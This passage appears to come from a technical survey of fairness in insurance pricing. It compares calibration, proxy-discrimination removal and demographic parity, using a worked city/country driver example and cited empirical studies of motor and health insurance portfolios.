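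These figures are evidence against large overcharges, but equal loss ratios are the wrong benchmark when insurers have fixed expenses. Suppose each policy has $50 of fixed expense and 65% of the premium is available for claims and fixed expenses. A policy with $150 of expected claims then costs $308, for a loss ratio of 49%. One with $300 of expected claims costs $538, for a loss ratio of 56%. Both prices are correct, so accurate pricing should produce higher loss ratios in areas with higher claims. The ZIP code figures also mix residents of different races. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* compares premiums and losses by race in Washington, D.C., to avoid this problem. Loss ratios also don't measure quality of service. Klein cites a study of complaints in Missouri that found worse service in ZIP codes with many minority residents.

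ProPublica journalists made a different comparison and got a much less favorable result. For *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, they collected quotes for one imaginary 30-year-old teacher with a clean driving record and compared ZIP codes with similar average claims per insured car. In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged over 10% more on average in minority ZIP codes. In riskier ZIP codes, 9 of 18 companies in Texas and 8 of 21 in California did so.

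Klein objects that ProPublica compared each company's premiums with the losses of all insurers in the area rather than the company's own. ProPublica had been able to check this for one company in California, a Nationwide subsidiary. The gap was 21% using Nationwide's own loss figures and 14% using the state's. This supports ProPublica's case, but the evidence comes from only one company.

Even with perfect data, the two approaches could disagree. ProPublica held claims equal and compared premiums, whereas calibration holds premiums equal and compares claims. Suppose again that half of the city drivers from group A drive little and cost 500. Under the tariff based on address and group, they pay 600, while city drivers from group B, who also cost 500, pay 500. The tariff is calibrated, yet people with the same expected cost pay different amounts depending on their group.

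### Measurements on real portfolios

Baumann and Loi tried their test on a public dataset of 678,013 French motor liability policies. They fitted a standard linear pricing model to 80% of the policies and checked it on the rest, sorting drivers into bands by premium and comparing claims with premiums in each band. The dataset has no legally protected trait, so they used the age of the car as a stand-in. A model without the car's age overcharged owners of cars under ten years old relative to owners of older ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Adding the car's age removed the systematic difference and slightly improved the predictions, lowering the average error measure from 0.59 to 0.58. Baumann and Loi warn that other data or models may not give the same result.

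Denuit and colleagues used almost the same data, with cars in three age groups. Their starting model charged far too little in the highest premium bands. They first matched premiums to claims in each band, ignoring the car's age. This cut the prediction error (Poisson deviance, where lower is better) from 36,311 to 33,883. They then removed the remaining differences between age groups, which cut the error only to 33,780. When they repeated the exercise with smoother methods and age as a continuous variable, the second step cut the error by just 11 points. They conclude that multicalibration improves a premium's performance, whereas fairness constraints usually worsen it. Their results support that for prediction error, but most of the improvement came from the first step. But in the version with three age groups, the second step lowered the Gini coefficient, which measures how well premiums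 separate low risks from high ones, from 0.724 to 0.688.

In *Dual evaluation of performance and fairness from machine learning models*, Israni, Daly and colleagues (2026) studied gender, which European insurers may not use to set prices. They fitted six kinds of model, from a standard linear one to boosted trees, to 64,515 comprehensive motor policies from France, with and without the driver's gender. Leaving gender out raised men's premiums and lowered women's under every model, so men subsidized women. To measure calibration, they split the premiums into five bands and compared the whole distribution of men's and women's losses in each, a stricter test than comparing averages. They saw no large differences for most of the data under the linear model, but still judged calibration "challenging for all models".

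It is hard to draw a firm conclusion about unfairness from that verdict. Israni and colleagues tested on 17% of the portfolio, and only about 13% of the policies had claims. That leaves roughly 1,450 policies with claims, split across five bands and two sexes, so chance alone could produce visible differences. They had also removed claims above €10,000, and the sexes may differ most in the largest claims.

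### What a calibrated tariff can leave out

A tariff can be calibrated and still leave out obvious differences in risk. In the table, the tariff based only on group is calibrated, because A drivers pay 560 and cost 560 on average, while B drivers pay 340 and cost 340. But a country driver from group A pays 160 too much, and a city driver from group B pays 160 too little. The unaware price is not calibrated, but on average it is half as far from expected cost as the group-only tariff.

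*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a related objection to the claim, often made by supporters, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. People belong to many groups at once. A premium of 560 corresponds to an expected cost of 560 for A drivers as a whole and 400 for A drivers who live in the country. The expected cost that the premium "means" therefore depends on how someone chose to divide the drivers.

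An insurer can respond by testing more groups. The tariff based only on group would fail if the insurer checked combinations of group and address. Baumann and Loi see multicalibration across many subgroups as the closest an insurer can come to actuarial fairness for individuals. They accept that somebody has to choose the groups on social and moral grounds, and that each group must be large enough to give a reliable average. Denuit and colleagues handle small groups by blending each group's own correction with the correction for everyone at the same premium. The group's own correction gets the weight w / (w + c), where w is the group's exposure in policy-years and c is a constant that the insurer chooses. With c at 100, a group with 50 policy-years gets a weight of one third. This keeps prices stable, but small minorities get the least correction for their own experience.

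Another reply is to measure separately how close premiums are to cost. Hansen and colleagues score a tariff by how far its premiums lie from individual benchmark prices, alongside its effects on protected groups. The tariff in the table based only on group would score poorly on distance from the benchmarks. Calibration works better as a check on how a tariff treats groups than as a complete rule for setting prices.

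More data can't resolve the objection about inherited disadvantage. If A drivers cost more because past discrimination left them with worse roads or longer commutes, they pay for it in full under calibrated pricing. Baumann and Loi reply that subsidies between unequal risks need the state. A government can fund them through taxes or make everyone buy cover at a uniform price, as some governments do for health insurance. That division of labor is reasonable if the government acts, but otherwise A drivers go on paying 220 more on average. No multicalibrated tariff can close that gap, because each group's average premium has to equal its average cost.

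## The proxy position: permitted factors must not stand in for a protected trait

An insurer that deletes a protected attribute from its data can still charge people for it. The unaware prices in the example, which the insurer fits to addresses alone, are averages of the two groups' costs, weighted by each group's share of the drivers in that place:

city: 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 500 = 580

country: 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 300 = 320

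The city and country prices differ by 260, but within either group, city drivers cost only 200 more than country drivers. The other 60 is a charge for group membership, which the insurer applies through the address without recording the group. City drivers are 60 percentage points more likely than country drivers to belong to A, and drivers in A cost 100 more, which accounts for the 60 (60% of 100).

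People who hold the proxy position accept the 200 and object to the 60. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, wrote the unaware price in a form that separates the two. In the earlier notation, let μ(x, d) be the actuarially fair price for someone with permitted factors x in group d, which they call the best-estimate price. Then

unaware price = E[Y | X = x] = Σ μ(x, d) × P(D = d | X = x), summed over the groups d

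The last term is the probability that a person with factors x belongs to group d. The insurer never has to calculate it, because any model that fits the claims well without D implicitly includes it.

### When a permitted factor acts as a proxy

According to Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) in *What is Fair?*, proxy discrimination requires two conditions. The permitted factors must help to predict the protected attribute, and the attribute must still affect expected cost once those factors are known. In the example, the effect is the product of the two, 60% times 100. The first condition would fail if both groups were spread evenly between city and country, because an address would not help to predict the group. The second fails if the permitted factors already explain the difference in cost, as recorded mileage could in the earlier example. Lindholm and colleagues give another example,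 in which driving data make gender unnecessary for predicting claims.

The definition also covers a factor's weight, so the same factor can be partly a proxy and partly a real predictor. Lindholm and colleagues contrast native language with diabetes. In some places language tracks race closely and has little direct connection with claims, so including it in a price would mainly reintroduce race. Diabetes directly raises health costs, but it is also more common in some ethnic groups, so part of its weight may reflect other cost differences between those groups. Banning diabetes as a rating factor would remove both parts, whereas Lindholm and colleagues want to remove only the part that stands in for ethnicity.

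### How to calculate a discrimination-free price

Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a model of claims that includes the protected attribute. In the example, this gives the four best-estimate prices of 600, 500, 400 and 300.
2. Choose one set of weights for the groups and use it for everyone. The groups' shares of the portfolio are the natural choice, here one half each.
3. For each combination of permitted factors, average the groups' prices using those weights.
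4. Compare total premiums with total expected claims, and correct any difference.

As a formula, the discrimination-free price is

μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(D = d), summed over the groups d

This price differs from the unaware price only in its weights, which no longer depend on x. City drivers now pay 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 500 = 550, and country drivers pay 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 300 = 350. The gap of 200 is the amount that location accounts for. The insurer collects 500 × 550 + 500 × 350 = 450,000, so premiums still cover expected claims. It can quote these prices without asking new customers which group they belong to, but it needs group data on past customers to fit the model.

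Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with invented health insurance data in which most smokers are women.

| | Claims per woman insured | Claims per man insured | Women's share | Unaware rate | Discrimination-free rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 85% | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 30% | 0.176 | 0.184 |

The unaware rates charge smokers for 0.053 more claims a year than non-smokers. Using the same gender weights for everyone reduces this gap to 0.016, so most of the original gap came from differences between women and men rather than from smoking.

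The correction can also work in the opposite direction. In a larger simulation by the same researchers, women had higher expected costs than men. When 80% of smokers were women, a neural network trained without gender charged all smokers, including men, extra for birth-related costs. When only 20% of smokers were women, the unaware price was too low for smokers because the network treated them as likely men, so the discrimination-free price for them was higher.

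The procedure works with any pricing model, from a linear one to a neural network. Lindholm and colleagues later showed that an insurer can also build the correction into the fitting by giving each claims record the weight P(D) / P(D | X). Records then count for more when they come from people whose group is underrepresented at their address. In the city, an A driver's record gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a B driver's gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The 400 A drivers and the 100 B drivers then carry equal total weight, and the weighted average is 550. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that Pope and Sydnor had already proposed essentially the same basic procedure in 2011, though without the probability theory or a way to correct the total.

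### Which weights to use

Weighting by the portfolio's own shares does not always produce the right total. It does in the example because location and group add separately to the cost. If city drivers from group A cost 700 instead of 600, total expected claims rise to 490,000, but equal weights give prices of 600 and 350, which bring in only 475,000.

| Correction | City price | Country price | Total premiums |
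|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 350 | 475,000 |
| Add 15 to every price | 615 | 365 | 490,000 |
| Raise every price by 3.2% | 619 | 361 | 490,000 |
| Give group A a weight of 60% | 620 | 360 | 490,000 |

Lindholm and colleagues discuss all three corrections and find none clearly right. Adding the same amount to every price spreads the shortfall equally, but when the total has to come down, subtracting the same amount from every price can push some below zero. With more than two groups, many sets of weights give the right total, so Lindholm and colleagues suggest the set closest to the groups' actual shares.

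The shortfall may be small, as it was in the smoking example (about 1%) and the larger simulation (0.2%). But in principle, the choice of weights affects how much city drivers pay relative to country drivers whenever location matters more for one protected group than for another. Two insurers could follow the method correctly and charge different amounts for the same address because their customers differ.

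### The case for removing proxies

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, who invented the method, argue from an extreme case in *Insurance Pricing* (2023), a short article for European actuaries. If the permitted factors predicted a customer's sex perfectly, there would be no practical difference between direct and indirect discrimination. An insurer could delete the column for sex and still charge women and men the same prices as before. Most real data predict protected traits imperfectly, so the insurer recovers only part of the old price difference. It is hard to see why a legislator who forbids the whole difference should accept part of it just because a model reintroduced it.

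City drivers do cost 260 more on average, so an actuary can reply that the 60 in the example is a real cost. It is, but it's the cost of belonging to group A, which the insurer may not charge for directly. The argument is therefore strong for anyone who already supports the ban on direct discrimination, but it doesn't justify the ban itself. Lindholm and colleagues leave the choice of protected traits to society.

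Proponents of the discrimination-free price also see it as moderate, because insurers can still price by risk. Demographic parity, which requires prices to have the same distribution in every group, could stop an insurer from charging smokers more if smoking were more common in one group. The discrimination-free price keeps the charge for smoking and removes only the effect of using smoking as a proxy for group membership.

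The law may not require even this much. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* points out that European guidelines on unisex pricing still permit true risk factors that correlate with gender. Lindholm and colleagues would also keep those factors, but with different weights. They do not claim that their definition matches the legal one in any country, and they say that an adjustment may be legally unnecessary if the proxy effect disadvantages no protected group.

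### Does the method depend on causes?

The discrimination-free price also has a causal interpretation. The 580 is the average cost of the drivers who now live in the city, most of whom belong to group A. The 550 is what the whole portfolio would cost per driver if everyone moved to the city and the address itself caused the difference of 200. Statisticians write the second quantity with a "do", for an action that sets a factor to a chosen value:

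E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ μ(x, d) × P(D = d), summed over the groups d

Lindholm and colleagues prove this for a simple causal model in which the protected attribute can affect both the permitted factors and the claims, and the permitted factors can affect the claims. The result fails if something unobserved influences both where people live and how often they crash, as might happen if cautious people prefer quiet areas. They consider the model's causal assumptions too hard to verify in practice, since an insurer never observes things like a driver's state of mind. They defend the formula on statistical grounds alone, because its fixed weights prevent the insurer from using an address to infer the group when setting the price, regardless of the causal relationships.

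Other researchers are less willing to leave causality out. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues report that participants at a 2023 workshop in Copenhagen could not agree on how far the technique relies on it. According to *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (Lim, Xu and Zhou, 2026), Araiza Iturria, Hardy and Marriott put the formula in a causal framework to identify where its use may be socially acceptable and where it may be inappropriate. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) uses causal graphs to define direct and indirect discrimination and to sort pricing methods into five families. It places the discrimination-free price in the "aware" family, since the insurer has to know the protected attribute to remove its influence.

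Counterfactual fairness is a stricter causal criterion. Hardy (2023), in *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, defines it as requiring the same premium if the protected attribute were different. Whether a price meets it depends on what else would have been different. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the criterion as holding other factors constant. On that reading, every price that doesn't use the group directly passes, including the unaware price. But if address can change with group, the discrimination-free price can fail. For example, a city driver from group A who would have lived in the country if born into group B would then have paid 350 instead of 550. Choosing between these readings requires deciding whether the effect of group on address is itself part of the unfairness.

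### What the correction leaves, and who pays for it

Removing the proxy effect changes the example less than critics of unequal prices might hope, and it moves prices further from cost.

| | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|
| City | 580 | 550 |
| Country | 320 | 350 |
| Average premium, group A | 528 | 510 |
| Average premium, group B | 372 | 390 |
| Gap between the averages | 156 | 120 |
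| Loss ratio, group A | 106% | 110% |
| Loss ratio, group B | 91% | 87% |
| Average distance from expected cost | 32 | 50 |

Group A drivers still pay 120 more on average, because more of them live in the city and the insurer still charges 200 for a city address. More than three quarters of the average gap therefore remains, so people who object to that gap will still object. Those who hold the calibration position will object to the loss ratios, because group B was already paying more than its claims cost and now pays even more.

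The correction doesn't help every member of group A either. Each city driver saves 30, and each country driver pays 30 more, including the 100 in group A. Those 100 benefited from the unaware price because the insurer in effect treated them as probable members of B. Their new price of 350 is closer to their expected cost of 400, but they may not see the increase as a remedy for discrimination.

As with the flat price, an insurer would find the correction hard to adopt alone. If a rival offered country drivers the unaware price of 320 and they all left, the insurer would lose 15,000 a year on its 500 city drivers, who cost 580 on average but pay 550. Lindholm and colleagues also warn that gender-neutral car insurance could worsen driving by making cover cheaper for more dangerous drivers.

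In a simulated portfolio with pregnancy costs for women aged 20 to 40, Lindholm and colleagues measured the mean squared error between prices and claims. The error was 100 when the price used gender and 197 for the unaware price. For the discrimination-free price, it was 218 with equal weights and 210 with weights that restored the total. Most of the loss of accuracy came from no longer using gender directly, and removing the proxy effect added comparatively little. The portfolio was designed to make these effects visible, so the figures don't show how large they typically are.

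The method's need for data on protected traits is a bigger practical obstacle. An insurer can't fit μ(x, d) without knowing d for some of its customers. Many insurers could find out a customer's sex, but customers may resent questions about religion or sexual orientation, or answer them untruthfully. Collecting the answers may also be open to legal challenge. Customers also have to trust that an insurer asking for their ethnicity is doing so to stop ethnicity from affecting premiums.

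Even complete records may not be enough. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college, where the insurer has no data on what a man with the same degree would cost. The insurer can drop the factor or assume that men and women differ as much as they do with other degrees, but it can't check that assumption. Similarly, if hardly any B drivers lived in the city, the insurer in the earlier example would have little evidence for the figure of 500. The estimates are therefore weakest where a factor most clearly reveals the group, which may also be where the correction matters most.

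### How large proxy effects are in real data

In *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) analysed a Québec insurer's data on about 768,000 vehicles insured in 2016 and 2017. They treated a low credit score as the protected trait, although insurers were allowed to use it at the time. They fitted boosted trees with 16 other factors and compared each driver's unaware price, which leaves out the credit score, with the discrimination-free price. The average claim cost was about $190 a year. On average, the unaware price was about $8 too high for drivers with low scores and about $5 too low for those with high scores.

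The effects on a few people were much larger than these averages. The researchers found the largest effect among drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance. These drivers made up 1.6% of the portfolio and paid roughly $70 too much, compared with average losses of $540. About 82% of them had low credit scores, but the rest also paid about $63 too much, because a proxy raises the price for everyone who resembles people with the trait, including those who don't have it. For some individual drivers, the overcharge reached 15 to 30%.

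The correction had the same side effects as in the example. The distance between the two groups' premium distributions fell only from about $63 to $50, while their loss ratios moved further apart. Côté and colleagues did not account for uncertainty in their estimates. About 97% of the records had no claim, so the figures for small segments may be less precise than they look.

Gender produced much weaker effects in two other datasets. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, split the effect of each permitted factor into a direct part and a proxy part, much as the 260 in the example splits into 200 and 60. For a trait with two groups,

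proxy effect of a factor = (change in the probability of belonging to the group) × (difference in expected cost between the groups)

In a car insurance portfolio, women's expected damage claims were about 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men. Age was the best predictor of gender but still a weak one, so the unaware and discrimination-free prices were almost the same. Even when the link between age and gender was artificially made about ten times stronger, the direct effect of age remained dominant.

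Their second dataset covered 172,559 policyholders in an undisclosed line of insurance. Women had 7.7% higher expected claim rates than comparable men, and a model using all 11 permitted factors predicted gender correctly 58% of the time. The researchers then changed one factor at a time for 1,000 policyholders. The median direct effect on the price was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. One influential category was associated with fewer claims but more common among women, so its proxy effect partly offset its direct effect.

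The difference from Québec fits the two conditions. A low credit score had a large effect on expected cost, and the other factors predicted a low score well. In the car portfolio, gender also had a large effect on cost, but the other factors predicted gender poorly. Abootalebi and colleagues deliberately used simple models, though, and predicted gender there from age alone. A more flexible model with more factors might predict it better. Huang and Hooker explain that regulators can look for the same effect by adding race to a pricing model and checking whether the weight on another factor changes. In the example, the weight on a city address would fall from 260 to 200.

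### Extensions of the method

Several extensions deal with missing or protected data. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues note that *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) introduced a model that can produce discrimination-free prices when only some customers have disclosed the trait. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* extends the approach to records that have been made private or contain noise. These methods make the data easier to collect, but the insurer still needs some information about the protected trait.

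In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) look for a set of probabilities, as close as possible to the real ones, under which small changes in any of several protected traits no longer affect the price. If no single set works for all the traits, they find one for each and merge them. Their method also covers prices that include a margin for unusually bad outcomes. They require expected losses to stay the same for each combination of permitted factors, so that premiums cover claims without cross-subsidies. City drivers in the example would therefore keep an expected cost of 580, including the 60 that Lindholm and colleagues, who define discrimination differently, set out to remove from the gap.

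In life and long-term care insurance, a premium depends on many yearly probabilities of becoming disabled, recovering or dying. An unfair price also matters more because customers may pay it for decades. Lim and colleagues estimate these rates with a series of ordinary regressions and apply the correction to each one. They demonstrate the method on a long-term care policy, using data from the University of Michigan's Health and Retirement Study. But a premium is a nonlinear function of the rates, so averaging each rate over the groups generally gives a different result from averaging the groups' premiums.

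Insurers may also start to use models that others have trained on outside data. Such a model turns a customer's record into an embedding, a list of numbers that the insurer can reuse in many pricing models. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that this training may make protected traits easier to infer, even if the insurer has deleted them from its own records. Checking the embedding alone can miss a proxy that appears only when the pricing model combines the embedding with other factors. Testing the pricing model without the embedding does not isolate the proxy's effect either, because it removes many characteristics at once. The paper proposes that insurers record, for each use, which embedding enters the calculation, which traits it reveals and what restrictions they apply.

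## The parity position: groups should pay the same, outright or among like risks

The average A driver pays 120 more than the average B driver under the discrimination-free price and 220 more under multicalibrated prices. People who hold the parity position object to this gap because they think a protected group should not pay more for insurance even if its members cost more to insure, or at least should not pay more than other people with similar risks.

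### Outright and conditional parity

Demographic parity, the outright version, requires premiums to have the same distribution in every group:

P(π ≤ p | D = A) = P(π ≤ p | D = B) for every premium p

If 30% of B drivers pay 400 or less, 30% of A drivers must as well. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, use a weaker form that compares only the averages:

E[π | D = A] = E[π | D = B]

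*Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing*, a survey of regulations and pricing models, also adapts the "four-fifths rule" from US employment law. The adapted rule would require the lower group's average premium to be at least 80% of the higher group's. The unaware prices in the example fail because 372 is 70% of 528. An insurer pricing by address alone would pass only if it charged city drivers at most 167 more than country drivers, although city driving costs 200 more.

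Conditional demographic parity compares only people who are alike on factors that a regulator has approved. With Z for those factors, it requires in its weaker form that

E[π | Z = z, D = A] = E[π | Z = z, D = B] for every z

*Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing* gives the number of car thefts in an area as an example of a factor that a regulator might approve, and a driver's speeding tickets as one it might not. The insurer could still use the tickets after removing their statistical link with the protected group. If the regulator approves no factors, this criterion is the same as demographic parity. If it approves everything except the protected attribute, any tariff that ignores the attribute meets the criterion.

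### Why error rates fit premiums badly

In hiring and lending, machine learning researchers often compare error rates across groups. A lender might check, for example, that it turns away the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. A premium can't be wrong in this sense, since a price of 580 was not a mistake just because the driver had no claim that year.

The closest equivalent for premiums is separation, which compares people with the same actual claims, but chance largely decides who has a claim. Suppose every claim in the example costs 5,000. In the city, 12% of group A drivers and 10% of group B drivers claim in a year. In the country, the figures are 8% and 6%. At best-estimate prices, drivers without a claim pay 559 on average in group A and 339 in group B. This gap of 220 is the same as for all drivers, and the gap among drivers who do claim is 213. Comparing people with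 the same claims therefore removes hardly any of the difference in risk, so separation requires almost the same thing as demographic parity.

Claim amounts also vary continuously, so few policyholders have exactly the same claims. Lim and colleagues note that continuous claims and premiums make the standard group criteria hard to apply, and that actuaries who use one of these criteria usually choose demographic parity.

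### How insurers can enforce parity

An insurer can change the data before fitting a model, change the fitting method, or adjust the finished prices. Each approach requires data on group membership.

One way to change the data is to predict each rating factor from the protected attribute and keep only the part left over. Suppose the insurer codes a city address as 1 and a country address as 0. The average is 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so a city driver from A gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a city driver from B gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A linear model fitted to these adjusted addresses gives the following prices:

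| | City | Country | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 490 | 290 | 450 |
| Group B | 610 | 410 | 450 |

Groups A and B pay the same average premium, and the insurer still charges 200 for a city address. But a city driver from B pays 120 more than a neighbor from A, despite costing the insurer 100 less.

Boonen and colleagues tried this method on two French car insurance datasets, with 100,000 and 17,001 policies, and found that it brought the average premiums of men and women closest together. They took this as a sign that men and women had about the same underlying risk. That doesn't follow, because in a linear model the method equalizes the averages, as it does here, however much the groups' costs differ.

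*Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) describes how to adjust finished prices in three steps. The insurer estimates the distribution of prices in each group, finds a common distribution close to all of them, and moves each group's prices to it. With two groups of equal size, the insurer in effect ranks drivers within each group and charges each driver the average of the two groups' best-estimate prices at that rank. At the middle rank, those prices are 600 in group A and 300 in group B, so drivers at that rank in both groups pay 450. In each group, 20% of drivers pay 350, 60% pay 450 and 20% pay 550.

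*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) proves that a common distribution of this kind, called a Wasserstein barycenter, gives the smallest mean squared error possible under demographic parity. In the example, the mean squared distance from expected cost is 14,500, compared with 18,500 for the flat price. According to *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), the unavoidable loss of accuracy equals the unfairness of the original prices, measured by how far the groups' distributions lie from the common one, so parity loses more accuracy the further apart the groups were to begin with. Because the 400 city drivers in group A are tied in the example, the insurer would have to draw lots to decide which 100 of them pay 550 and which 300 pay 450. Ties would be rarer with many rating factors.

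### Adversarial training

Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, build parity into the fitting. They train two models against each other. The pricing model predicts claims from the permitted factors. The second model, called the adversary, sees only the resulting price and tries to guess the protected attribute. The pricing model then minimizes

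error in predicting claims − λ × adversary's error in guessing the attribute

Because of the minus sign, the pricing model's total is lower when its prices make the group harder for the adversary to guess. Training alternates between several small steps that improve the adversary's guesses and one step that lowers the pricing model's total. The insurer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives an ordinary unaware model, and larger values put more weight on parity. In the example, an adversary given the unaware prices can guess A for 580 and B for 320 and be right 80% of the time. With a flat price, it would be right only half the time.

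A simple adversary may miss some forms of dependence. If the attribute is age, an adversary that minimizes squared error may detect no dependence once the average age is the same at every price, even though one price could go only to equal numbers of people aged 20 and 70, and another only to people aged 45. Grari and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the highest possible correlation between any transformation of the price and any transformation of the attribute. It is zero only if price and attribute are independent.

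Neither version measures the size of the gap between the groups' premiums. A capable adversary could guess a customer's group as well from prices of 451 and 449 as from prices of 580 and 320, although few people would object to a difference of 2. An insurer using this method should also check the size of the gap.

Grari and colleagues found a further problem with how insurers usually build prices. Insurers often condense dozens of facts about a car or a neighborhood into one risk score, which they feed into the final model. If the adversary acts only on the final model, that model can reduce the weight on the whole score but can't remove just the part related to gender. Grari and colleagues instead train the scores and the price together. They tested both designs on 100,000 French car liability policies, predicting whether a policyholder would claim, with gender as the protected attribute.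 Accuracy fell as parity improved under every method, but training everything together was more accurate at each level of parity.

### The case for equal prices

Supporters of parity appeal to solidarity, the principle that members of a pool should share its costs equally. Fröhlich and Williamson connect its modern form to the surge in workplace accidents between about 1870 and 1910. Courts had treated an accident as somebody's fault, but the number of accidents across a country was fairly regular, although nobody could predict which workers would be hurt. Welfare states came to treat accidents as a cost for society to share, and equal contributions seemed fair because everyone was equally ignorant of their own fate.

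Insurers can no longer say they are equally ignorant of everyone's risk, because they now know more about who is likely to claim. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) separates two ideas that this older argument combined. Under chance solidarity, people with the same risk share the cost of bad luck, which supports sufficiency. Under risk solidarity, people with different risks also share the cost of those differences, which supports equal premiums. The paper finds risk solidarity appropriate for very few types of insurance, with health cover as the usual example. Defenders of parity therefore need a reason to apply risk solidarity to other types.

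One argument for charging everyone the same is that some insurance is compulsory. Someone who needs a car to get to work can't easily refuse car insurance where the law requires it, so the premium resembles a tax more than an ordinary purchase. The usual defense of private insurance as an exchange that benefits both sides is weaker when one side has no choice. Compulsion also keeps low-risk drivers in the pool. According to *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing*, compulsory injury cover for motorists in the Australian Capital Territory uses community rating, meaning everyone pays the same for the same product. Another argument is that high-risk people may be unable to afford a price based on their risk. Chalkias (2025), in *That's Not Fair*, describes solidarity as a way for societies to subsidize them.

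The strongest argument for comparing protected groups in particular concerns past injustice. Suppose A drivers live in the city because landlords and lenders kept earlier generations out of the countryside. The 120 that the discrimination-free price leaves in place is then a result of that exclusion. Because it is a real cost caused by the address, neither calibration nor the removal of proxies gives a reason to take it out of the price. Parity does give a reason, and its supporters can accept every figure in the actuary's model and still deny that A drivers should bear the cost.

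But equal prices are an imprecise remedy. Under the flat price of 450, group B as a whole pays 55,000 more than its expected claims, and group A pays 55,000 less. Even so, the 100 country drivers in group A each pay 50 more than they are expected to claim, and the 100 city drivers in group B each pay 50 less. The flat price also doesn't vary with income. Fröhlich and Williamson treat income-adjusted premiums as a separate form of solidarity, closer to a tax than to insurance.

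### Objections and replies

Chalkias also describes the objection that subsidized premiums may make people feel less responsible for limiting their own risk. Conditional parity can meet much of this objection if the regulator approves factors that drivers control, such as mileage. The objection is weaker when applied to equalizing prices between groups whose costs differ because of where their members grew up.

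A more technical objection is that parity depends on who an insurer's customers are. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, imagine two companies using the same permitted factor. The factor fully explains average claims, so the protected attribute adds nothing to the price. Among one company's customers, the factor has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute, and among the other's it has none. Demographic parity would let only the second company use the factor without adjustment. The price also fails separation and the strict form of sufficiency, although it passes the form that compares average claims.

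The same can happen with the drivers. If half of each group lived in the city, an insurer could charge 550 there and 350 in the country and satisfy parity. The insurer in the example, which prices by address alone, has to charge 450 everywhere. A regulator could avoid this by testing all tariffs on one reference population, as the framework of Hansen and colleagues allows. The rules would then be consistent for customers, but the groups' premiums might still differ within a particular company.

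Actuaries can also object that many methods for achieving parity discriminate directly, because the price depends on the customer's group. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented data in which the men are on average ten years older than the women. One method equalizes the two age distributions by pricing a woman of 35 like a man of 45. Another adjusts the finished prices and gives women of 30 and 50 the same discount because their expected costs are equal. The costs come partly from pregnancy at 30 but from aging at 50, so a discount meant to spread the cost of pregnancy also goes to women of 50, whose costs don't include it.

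From 1981, the US Department of Labor promoted "race norming", which converted job applicants' test scores into ranks within their own racial group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice in employment. Ranking drivers within their group to set their premiums is much the same procedure. A defender of parity can reply that a flat price doesn't treat people differently by group, and that adversarial training needs the protected attribute only while fitting the model. But if an insurer has few rating factors, these approaches may leave it with little it can use to tell risks apart.

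Equal average prices can also hide subsidies that few people would choose. In the larger French dataset, Boonen and colleagues found that young women paid more than their best-estimate price while young men paid less, although the women had lower expected costs. The unaware price, which leaves out gender, had the same effect. It also reversed the original gap, so that women paid more than men on average.

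Some proposals limit price differences rather than eliminate them. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, cite survey research suggesting that the public accepts some subsidy as long as prices broadly follow risk. They compare people who are alike on every permitted factor and require the lowest premium among them to be at least a share α of the highest. The premiums in each such class must also cover its expected claims. With α at 0.9, the most accurate prices in the example are 593 and 533 for city drivers from groups A and B, and 349 and 314 for country drivers. US health insurance law already sets limits of this kind, such as a three-to-one cap on the ratio between premiums for different ages.

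Zhang and colleagues call the other end of their scale, where α is 1, "solidarity". In the example, the price at that end is the unaware price, which would not satisfy someone who wants demographic parity.

### Why parity and calibration conflict

Even a perfect pricing model could not satisfy both parity and multicalibration when the groups' average costs differ. The proof takes two lines:

If E[Y | π, D] = π, then averaging over the premiums in each group gives E[π | D] = E[Y | D].

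So if E[π | D = A] = E[π | D = B], then E[Y | D = A] = E[Y | D = B].

In the example, multicalibration requires averages of 560 and 340, while parity requires equal averages. Weakening calibration to ordinary sufficiency doesn't remove the conflict if parity applies to the whole distribution of premiums. When people who pay the same also cost the same, two groups with identical premium distributions must have the same average cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same point about actuarial fairness. It adds that community rating always treats like cases alike, whereas actuarial fairness also requires insurers to treat different cases differently.

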